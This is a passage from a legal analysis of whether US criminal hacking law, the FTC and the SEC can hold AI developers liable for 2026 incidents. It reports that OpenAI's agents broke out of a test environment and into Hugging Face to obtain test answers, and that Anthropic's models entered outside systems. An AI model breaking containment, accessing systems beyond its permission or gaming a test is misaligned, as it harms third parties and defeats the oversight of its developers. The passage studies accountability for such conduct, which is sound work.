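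Cohen and colleagues base their case for liability on the third row, arguing that a company recklessly disregards a known risk when it switches off safeguards, gives a very capable model the task of exploiting software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world. A jury might well agree that this is reckless. But (a)(5)(B) requires the access to be intentional, and the recklessness concerns only the damage. The provision fits an intruder who breaks into a hospital's server to look around and recklessly knocks out the appointment system. A laboratory with a poorly isolated test environment was careless about whether the access happened at all, and the CFAA has no offense of recklessly letting access happen.

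The laboratory might also have caused no "damage", which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file leaves the original intact. The victim's costs of investigating and cleaning up count as "loss", but even the offence in the last row requires both damage and loss. If agents changed or deleted anything on the victim's servers, there would be damage, but the question of intent would remain.

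Two earlier cases come closest to involving software that acts without its maker. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more harm than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a software update that the manufacturer sent to cars over the air caused damage that nobody wanted. A federal court in Georgia held that the complaint adequately alleged intent.

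Cohen and colleagues find support in both cases for charging a company over its AI agents, but the support is thin. Morris wrote his program to get into computers on which he had no account, and Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars. In each case a human had picked the kind of computer that the software would enter, whereas by OpenAI's account, its agents picked Hugging Face. *Bowen* was also a civil suit at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's version of events is true. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

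Victims who sue under the CFAA must also show a violation, so they have to prove the same intent a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could rely on recklessness or foreseeability. However, the CFAA rules out suits for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a company would surely argue that this covers a complaint about a badly contained model.

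### The Justice Department's own condition

DOJ's charging policy also includes the knowledge requirement. Under *9-48.000*, the part of the Justice Manual on the CFAA, prosecutors will not bring a charge of access "without authorization" unless nobody with the power to permit the access had done so under any circumstances, at the time of the conduct the defendant "knew of the facts" that made the access unauthorized, and prosecution would serve the department's goals of privacy and cybersecurity.

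DOJ says this awareness could be proved by technology meant to keep people out, a clear message telling the defendant to stay away, or the defendant's own statements or behavior. Such evidence is usually enough against a human hacker, because a person who has to use a stolen password knows that access is restricted. When an AI agent does the hacking, the agent encounters the restriction, and the engineer who launched it may not know about it.

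A warning letter would not solve this problem either. If Hugging Face wrote to every AI laboratory to say that no agent may enter its internal systems, the letter would prove that the laboratories knew they lacked permission, but not that any of them knew, at the time of an intrusion, that its agent was inside.

### Four lawyers on the same facts

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate subcommittee that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes lawyers with different views, including Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in DOJ's computer crime section, who said, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, a former senior DOJ official,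 told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies were trying to do this, and thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer.

Ohm and Raj disagree less than the quotations suggest. Ohm's substitution shows that the agents did everything a criminal hacker does, and Raj does not deny this. But the indictment works only after the substitution, because an employee's intent counts as the company's and an agent's does not. Ohm also told the senators that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on proving human intent, and proposed a new law imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Bailey was less hopeful about legislation and doubted that amending the CFAA would help,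 on the grounds that such laws should be neutral between technologies.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer at Rimon, disagrees with Bailey and Raj. Kajunju thinks the first company to have an agent incident could say it did not know its model was capable of this. After a second, third and fourth incident, "we can't say that anymore", and another would be "at a minimum" a knowing one.

### Does repetition amount to knowledge?

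Kajunju is right that the companies can no longer claim to be surprised when their models hack. Their staff now know that the models can do this, and OpenAI's staff may have known before July if California's allegation is true. But DOJ has to prove that staff were aware of a particular instance of access, and knowing that the models tend to hack is not enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 80 losses of control came out of 100,000 test runs. The chance of losing control in any one run is then 0.08 percent, so an engineer who starts a run can honestly expect it to stay under control. Over the next 5,000 runs, however, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.9992^5000, or about 98 percent. The company is therefore practically certain that some run will go wrong, even though the engineer does not know that a particular run will.

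Criminal law does not usually treat the company's kind of certainty as knowledge. A carmaker that sells a million cars is practically certain that some of them will be in fatal crashes, and nobody charges it with knowing homicide. Prosecutors look for knowledge about a particular act. (Losing control of an agent also covers much that harms nobody outside the laboratory, so 80 losses of control may mean far fewer break-ins.)

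Repeated incidents do prove that the company was aware of the risk, which makes it reckless if it does too little about it. Recklessness about access is not enough for a federal hacking charge under the CFAA, but recklessness can support other charges, such as manslaughter under state law if an agent's actions killed someone. If an agent broke out nearly every time in a certain setup, and a laboratory ran that setup again with a live connection, a jury could fairly conclude that the laboratory knew what would happen.

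Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They think a documented analysis can defeat a claim of recklessness. It can if the containment was good, but it also proves that the company was conscious of the risk. If the document describes the danger clearly and the containment plan is weak, it would help the prosecutor.

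### Looking away

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness.

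Most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents falls short of the test. Missing a warning, as California says OpenAI did, is not a deliberate step to avoid learning something. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats the Reuters account that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until someone had alerted the FBI. If so, its monitoring was poor, which is at worst reckless. Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents all along but had not read them with this question in mind, and having them did not give it knowledge of what they showed.

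The doctrine of willful blindness would apply to a manager who thinks the agents have probably got out again and orders the network monitor turned off to avoid finding out. Prosecutors would most need a whistleblower or a seized chat log to find evidence of this. A laboratory that only declines to read its old transcripts is in a different position, because DOJ looks at what the defendant knew at the time of the access, and refusing to look afterward cannot change that.

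### Adding up what employees know

Prosecutors can also try to prove a company's knowledge by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the legally required reports of large cash transactions. A federal appeals court approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge.

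At an AI laboratory, one engineer might know that the test environment could reach the internet, another might have seen odd traffic, and a third might know that the models were searching for the answers to the test. Together, these facts come close to knowledge that an agent was attacking somebody.

The theory of pooling employees' knowledge has two weaknesses here. Other courts have been wary of it, particularly for proving intent. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it as a way to prove that a government contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. Pooling can also establish only knowledge, and the CFAA requires intentional access. Three employees who each know a harmless fact have not together formed an intention. In *Bank of New England* the jury could find willfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its specific legal duty to file reports, but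 AI laboratories have no equivalent federal duty.

Pooling is harder to apply in Anthropic's case because the relevant facts may have been spread across two companies. Irregular provided the internet connection, and Anthropic's staff believed there was none. Pooling combines the knowledge of one company's employees, so a prosecutor would have to argue that Irregular's staff were acting as Anthropic's agents, in the legal sense, before including what they knew.

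### Letting it run

A prosecutor's most promising theory needs no special doctrine. If an employee learned that an agent was inside another company's system, had the power to stop it, and kept it running, the access from then on was arguably intentional. The employee also knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, which would satisfy DOJ's condition. A defense lawyer would reply that failing to stop something is not the same as doing it. But the company is supplying the computers and paying for the agent's work, which looks more like continuing an act than standing by.

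The timeline is therefore the most important evidence. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called it reckless that testing continued after the behavior came to light. The Reuters account, in which OpenAI noticed late, suggests otherwise. Both could be true if staff saw the models misbehaving inside the test before they knew about Hugging Face. A prosecutor would want to know who saw what between 9 July, when the models got out, and the moment OpenAI shut them down. A grand jury could subpoena OpenAI's internal messages, which contain the answer.

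Prosecutors might also find it easier to charge people for what they did after the hack, such as deleting logs or lying to the FBI, because those crimes have human defendants and prosecutors have experience proving them.

### The exception for security research

Since May 2022, DOJ policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. DOJ presented the policy, which Bailey helped develop, as the first such instruction to its prosecutors. Researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems had complained for years that the law made them criminals.

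Under DOJ's definition of good-faith security research, the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the resulting information primarily to improve the safety of the class of devices, machines or online services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. The prosecutor should decline the case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, this kind of research.

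The definition fits the Hugging Face incident badly, even though a laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills is doing security research in the everyday sense. OpenAI argued after the breach that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But the agents entered Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, not to test its security. Whether OpenAI designed the exercise to avoid harm is open to argument, since it built a closed environment but also turned down the safeguards. OpenAI also learned mainly about its own models.

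Claiming the exception would also make little sense for OpenAI, because the policy excuses people who accessed a computer on purpose for a good reason. OpenAI would have to say that it meant to access Hugging Face's systems, which prosecutors cannot prove. The planned part of the test, inside OpenAI's own environment, needed no exception because OpenAI had permission to attack its own machines.

The policy could matter if a laboratory instead sends an agent to look for flaws in an outside website, intending to report them to the owner, and the agent also copies the customer database. Because the laboratory intended some access, it would face a real risk of prosecution under the CFAA, and the policy's exception would be its main protection. Prosecutors would look closely at whether the laboratory had designed the work to avoid harm, which would be difficult to show after the summer of 2026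 if the agent lacked tight limits.

### If the evidence were there

Even with sufficient evidence, prosecutors would have to decide whether a case was worth bringing. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that DOJ has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, Zweiback said, DOJ would have to decide as a matter of discretion whether to "make an example" of the company.

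For hacking cases, DOJ adds several factors to its general list. Deterrence matters more when the type of crime is new or growing, or the technique is novel or sophisticated, and agent incidents meet all of these conditions. Access to government systems or a threat to critical infrastructure would also favor charges. Other factors weigh against charges in the Hugging Face break-in. Prosecutors consider the effect on the victim, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs. They also consider whether the break-in served a larger criminal scheme, and nobody has suggested that it did.

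A U.S. Attorney's office must consult DOJ's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. It must also inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before acting against certain written recommendations from that section. A first case against a frontier developer would therefore almost certainly reach the department's leadership.

### What Patel and Blanche have said

At a congressional hearing in mid-September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Hawley that, given its resources, the bureau needed to go after people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said the FBI could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed.

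Taken literally, Patel's answer is a promise not to pursue any of the companies discussed here. His test is purpose, a stricter standard than that of the CFAA or DOJ's charging policy. Under it, even a company that knowingly left an agent inside a victim's network might escape prosecution, because it had not built the model to commit crimes. But Patel's example was a criminal who alters somebody else's model, and no such person was involved at OpenAI or Anthropic. He did not say what should happen to a developer that was careless with its own model. He also gave the answer at a hearing, with no memo to support it, and the FBI investigates crimes but does not decide whom to charge.

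Attorney General Todd Blanche, who does have authority over charges, has been less specific. He said that DOJ did not intend to regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the field who broke criminal law. This leaves open whether an agent incident violates criminal law. A company's lawyers could not safely rely on either statement, though Patel's would probably reassure them.

The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face case in July (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), and by 24 September it had announced no investigation of any developer. No federal criminal inquiry into an agent incident appears to have become public between then and early December. DOJ does not normally confirm that an investigation exists, so one could be under way.

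The department did bring a criminal case involving OpenAI that autumn, in which the company was the victim. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors accuse an OpenAI employee of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. That case has a human defendant whose alleged act would be evidence of intent.

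Others have used civil tools against the developers. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the FTC was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other companies by the start of October. California has sued OpenAI (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued the company on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It wants no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the group's suit is "completely without merit".

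## What can the Federal Trade Commission do about unsafe AI?

The Federal Trade Commission can bring a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act without proving that anyone at a company meant to do harm. A hacking charge would probably fail because prosecutors would need an employee who intended the break-in. The FTC would have a fairly ordinary case against a developer that made false safety claims to customers. A case against a developer whose carelessness let its agents escape would be new, and a court might reject it. In either case, the FTC would most likely get an order about the company's future conduct and little or no money.

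### The tests for deception and unfairness

Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a company breaks the law if it fails either one.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement divides the deception test into three parts:

- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find a person who was fooled.
- The people it is likely to mislead are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its product at children, the FTC considers how a reasonable child would understand the claim.
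- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually treats claims about safety the same way.

A company that makes a false claim deceives its customers even if it believes the claim. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an AI company advertises that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with hacking, it should have test results supporting that figure before the advertisement runs.

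Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a threat to health or safety, and a small loss to each of many people can qualify. Because the test covers likely injury, the FTC can in principle act before anyone gets hurt.

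Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does people's shopping, and its website says the agent always asks before spending more than $50. If the agent often doesn't ask, the company has deceived its customers, even if they wanted every purchase so far. Suppose instead that the website doesn't mention this and the agent empties several hundred bank accounts. That is probably unfair, because the customers lost money without warning and the few seconds the agent saved by not asking don't justify the loss.

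### What the FTC can win

The FTC cannot collect a civil penalty for a first breach, and since 2021 it has found it much harder to recover consumers' money. It had won $1.27 billion from a payday lender that misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, by suing under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to grant a "permanent injunction". Courts had read those words for decades to include refunds, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that they do not.

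The FTC still has several routes, and what it can get depends on which one fits the case.

| Route | What the FTC has to show | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative complaint | A breach of Section 5 | An order to stop |
| Injunction in federal court | The company is breaking the law or is about to | An injunction |
| Second lawsuit, after a final administrative order | A reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages |
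| Lawsuit over a broken FTC rule | The company broke a specific rule, such as the one on telemarketing | Refunds; civil penalties if it knew |
| Lawsuit over a broken FTC order | The company broke the order | Civil penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025 |

A carelessly run AI test would not meet the standard in the third row, because it would not be dishonest. The fourth row would not apply either, because no FTC rule covers the containment of AI agents. The remaining options are an order or an injunction, with penalties if the company breaks it.

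Penalties for breaking an FTC order can be very large. Facebook (now Meta) paid nothing when it settled with the FTC in 2012 over misleading privacy claims, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order.

An order can also be expensive without a fine. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. An order to delete a frontier model could cost its owner more than any fine. But so far the FTC has ordered deletion only where a company had misused the data behind the model, which is very different from ordering deletion because a model behaves badly.

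### From robot lawyers to fake eavesdropping

The FTC's recent AI cases are nearly all about "AI washing", false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In September 2024, under then-chair Lina Khan, it announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Three were against schemes that promised people easy income from online shops supposedly run with AI. One of them, FBA Machine, advertised a "7-figure business" and cited clients earning over $100,000 a month, according to *FTC Launches "Operation AI Comply" to Combat Deceptive AI Claims*. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The fifth, against the writing tool Rytr, had a very different outcome from the others.

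Two months later the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its scanners told weapons from harmless objects. Of these cases, Evolv's is the most relevant to unsafe AI, because people relied on the product for their physical safety. But the FTC objected to what Evolv said about the scanner, and did not claim that selling an unreliable scanner was illegal in itself.

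Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, replaced Khan as chair in January 2025 and kept bringing this kind of case. The FTC alleged that Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company called 98 percent accurate, was 53 percent accurate on general writing. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) attributes the gap to the training data, which was mainly academic text, although the company told customers it had used a much wider range. Air AI, which sold AI-related business opportunities, agreed in March 2026 to an $18 million judgment over its claims about earnings and refunds. The FTC settled for $50,000 because the company and its operators could not pay, CFO Dive reported.

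In May 2026, the FTC brought a case against CMG Media and two smaller firms that had sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening". The service supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's phones and other smart devices and then target advertisements at those people. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a markup. The firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC said it would use to compensate CMG's customers.

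DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024 and notes that the customers were other businesses in seven of the last eight. The firm adds that the FTC would have had only "a limited path" to the money if the three companies had fought, because the complaints alleged only violations of the FTC Act. Settlements can include sums that a court could not have ordered directly.

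According to DiResta, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still brings cases about what companies claim about them. The statement on AI accuracy that it proposed in July 2026 also relies on the law against deception. None of this work required the FTC to judge whether a powerful AI system was under control, and most of the defendants were small. The FTC has shown that it will punish false claims about AI, but this is useful only against developers that have made such claims.

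### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells subscribers an AI writing service, which in 2024 included a feature for writing customer reviews. A user typed in a few words and got back a detailed review, often with particulars the user had not supplied. In its complaint, the FTC argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine under which a company can be liable for equipping others to mislead the public. It also argued that offering the feature was unfair. Under Khan, the FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in bulk, Broadband Breakfast reported.

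Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The Republican commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

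The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the means and instrumentalities doctrine can apply: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, a product is inherently deceptive, or a supplier knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to break Section 5. The commissioners concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. It had not written any deceptive marketing, and the feature had an honest use, since a real customer could edit a first draft. The complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that any had been published. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

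On unfairness, the commissioners found that the complaint contained no facts showing that the feature had injured consumers or was likely to. The complaint also claimed that the feature had little or no legitimate use, even though it described a tool that helped people write reviews quickly.

The point about injury is hard to answer, because the FTC had not identified any fake review that misled a shopper. The point about knowledge is weaker, because somebody who generates thousands of reviews has not bought thousands of products, and a company holding those records arguably had reason to know what the reviews were for. No court weighed these arguments, and nobody argued for keeping the order. Under the FTC's procedure, the party that can object to a change is the company bound by the order, and Rytr welcomed this one.

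Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* takes the decision to mean that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. This makes it unlikely that the FTC will bring a case against a frontier developer based only on what customers might do with its model. But the FTC kept the rule about suppliers who know, or have reason to know, of a customer's deception. Large AI developers monitor how customers use their models far more closely than a small writing service does. A developer that keeps serving an account its own monitoring has flagged for running fake shops is in a worse position than Rytr was.

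### The inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The New York Post had first reported the investigation that day. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents. The agency's spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Most of the detail comes from an unnamed senior official.

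*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before the OpenAI incident, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer. An official said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the break-in at Hugging Face made the matter more urgent.

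The official said that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including at METR. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had used METR to independently investigate their agent incidents. The FTC Act mostly covers organizations that operate for profit, so the FTC probably could not sue METR over its own conduct. The agency can still demand evidence from anyone likely to have it, and METR may know more than any other outsider about what happened at the two companies.

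The FTC sent its first demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, whose source said that demands to third-party AI organizations would follow. The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents about privacy policies. This combination suggests that investigators want to build a deception case by comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew. A company can ask the FTC to narrow such a demand, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

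By early December, the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement. Only two months had passed, and this would not be surprising even after two years. An earlier inquiry into OpenAI, which became public in July 2023 and covered data security and false statements about people, does not seem to have led to a case. The FTC may also learn a great deal that it cannot use, because an alarming test result does not in itself violate Section 5.

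Ferguson has hinted at a wider theory. In a September interview he suggested that developers who give agents instructions in a cybersecurity test should be liable for the harm if the test ends in a hack, and he has said that the country should look to existing laws before writing new ones. He also co-chairs the President's new Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, Curi reports. (That mandate could have an awkward side effect. The Justice Department's leniency policy rewards only voluntary disclosure, so if the mandate amounts to a duty to tell the department, reporting an incident may no longer earn a company a declination.)

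### When a company breaks a safety promise

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, the President and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A summary accompanying The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre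 expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and said the commitments were voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Neither description suggests that the government could sue a company for ignoring it. Any legal force the accord has probably comes from the law against deception, because a company that tells the public it does something, and doesn't, may have misled its customers.

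For more than two decades, the FTC has argued that a company violates Section 5 if it promises in its privacy policy not to share customers' data and then shares it, even though it never had to make the promise. Showing that few customers had read the policy would not help the company much. The same reasoning could apply to the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others publish, in which a developer says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that has them.

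Safety promises differ from privacy promises in some ways that would help a developer's lawyers.

Many of the safety commitments AI companies make are too vague to break. Nobody can prove that a company's controls were not "robust" unless the company has defined the word. The accord's follow-up is more specific. According to the White House, the companies will hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date.

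A broken promise is also not automatically a lie. The FTC would have a strong case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if the promise implied something false about the present. If a developer misses the December date and says so, customers know it is late. If it announces in January that an auditor has confirmed its controls, but the auditor's report, which the FTC can obtain, lists three serious failures, the developer has made a false statement of fact.

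Companies can also reserve the right to change their safety commitments. In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and that it would do so publicly. Customers who have been told this can hardly claim they were deceived if OpenAI makes such a change.

The most serious difficulty is materiality. Unlike a privacy policy, which is about the customer's own data, a safety framework is mostly about risks to everybody, such as help with biological weapons. Somebody choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care how the developer tests for those risks. The FTC could rely on its presumption that express claims and claims about safety are material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption. The argument would be much easier with business customers. A bank that lets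 an AI agent into its own network surely cares whether the developer can contain the agent, and the FTC has shown in its AI-washing cases that it is willing to protect businesses.

Whether a false statement counts as deception under Section 5 also depends on who receives it. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they had no internet access, but this was not deception, because a model is not a consumer. If the company had told its customers the same thing, the FTC would have a claim to examine. False statements to investors are mainly the SEC's responsibility.

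There is little evidence yet that the FTC will enforce voluntary AI promises. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, that they would test models internally and externally before release, and no public FTC case seems to have resulted. Several state attorneys general are testing a related theory. On 14 October they sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

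Relying on deception claims also discourages companies from making specific safety commitments. If the FTC started suing companies for breaking their safety frameworks, a sensible general counsel would tell the safety team to write shorter, vaguer ones. The companies that promised least would then face the least risk of a suit, even if their models were the most dangerous.

An FTC order would close that gap for a company that had agreed to one. The order Facebook accepted in 2019 required an independent privacy committee on its board, compliance officers and regular outside assessments. The AI accord has much the same structure, and Mark Zuckerberg, who outlined its steps to reporters, already runs a company bound by such an order. If the FTC found that a signatory of the accord had breached Section 5, it could write the company's own promises into a consent order, and each later failure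 to keep them could lead to a fine.

### Is it unfair to let an agent loose?

If a developer has made no false claim, the FTC has to rely on its authority over unfair practices. Some experts suggested to CyberScoop that the FTC could define unauthorized hacks by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers. However, the FTC could fine a developer only for a second offense, and whether the hacks are unfair depends mostly on whether the victim counts as a consumer.

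Most of the known victims, including Hugging Face, are companies. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when they buy things. In 2008, in *FTC v. IFC Credit*, a federal court in Illinois accepted this in a case about equipment leases sold to small businesses and nonprofits, partly out of deference to the agency's reading of its own statute. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way, so another court might look at the question afresh. The facts here are also less favorable to the FTC, because the businesses in the AI-washing cases had bought something from the defendant, whereas Hugging Face bought nothing from the agents that broke into it.

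*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) would help the FTC argue that a company can be responsible for harm to people who aren't its customers. Neovi ran a website that let people create checks on any bank account without properly verifying that the account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court held that Neovi had caused those strangers substantial injury, even though they had never dealt with Neovi and the fraudsters had typed in the account numbers. The causal link is more direct when an AI agent does the harm, because only the developer's own software comes between the developer and the injury.

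A more cautious FTC would focus on the hacked company's users rather than the company itself. If agents took customers' personal data or knocked out a service that the public depended on, the people affected would be consumers under any definition. But the FTC would need evidence that these people were injured or were likely to be, and a general fear of AI agents would not be enough. Most of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. A silent intrusion that exposed no personal data and caused no losses is probably not a substantial injury, and after Rytr the FTC would find it hard to argue otherwise.

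The FTC should have less trouble showing that victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Hugging Face did not know about the test and had no chance to opt out of it, so the FTC would have a response if a developer argued that the company should have had better security.

The remaining part of the unfairness test weighs costs against benefits. The closest precedent is a 2015 case in which a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham, whose poor security had allowed hackers to break in three times and steal guests' card details. The court described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the likely harm at a given level of security with the cost of improving it. Suppose better isolation for an AI test would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 20 percent to 2 percent, and a break-in would do $10 million of damage to other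 people. The isolation would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm (0.18 × $10 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it would fail the unfairness test.

Testing models for hacking ability helps defenders, and a developer would say so, much as OpenAI did after the breach. But the FTC would be objecting to the poor isolation, and a well-isolated test brings most of the same benefit. The developer would have a stronger argument that some tests are worthless without a live connection, since real attackers have one. The court would then have to decide how much realism a test needs, probably after hearing experts from both sides, and the companies would know far more about this than the FTC.

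If the FTC won a case against an AI developer, it would have to write an order specific enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security program, because the order did not make clear what the company had to do or stop doing. An order telling an AI developer to contain its agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify the controls, such as banning outgoing internet connections for agents being tested with reduced safeguards, or requiring that a named person be able to shut down every agent. Such rules are enforceable but may be out of date within a year. A company that settles can agree to looser terms, although it could still dispute their meaning if the FTC later sought penalties.

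The FTC would also have to reconcile the case with its own recent policy. Under the AI Action Plan, the FTC is supposed to avoid theories of liability that unduly burden innovation, and it relied on that plan in Rytr. Ferguson could distinguish the two cases fairly easily. Rytr supplied a tool that other people might have misused, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself when they broke into Hugging Face, which then had to clean up the intrusion. He could not easily bring a case over a near miss, because the FTC faulted the complaint against Rytr for showing no injury.

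## What can securities enforcement reach?

The Securities and Exchange Commission can fine a company over its first false statement, which the FTC cannot do under Section 5 alone. The statement has to concern the sale or trading of securities, but private frontier developers regularly sell securities to investors, and Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. A developer that lied to investors about the safety of its models could therefore face a fine. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have brought such a case, and its AI cases have concerned simpler lies.

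### What the SEC has to prove

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids half-truths, meaning true statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule.

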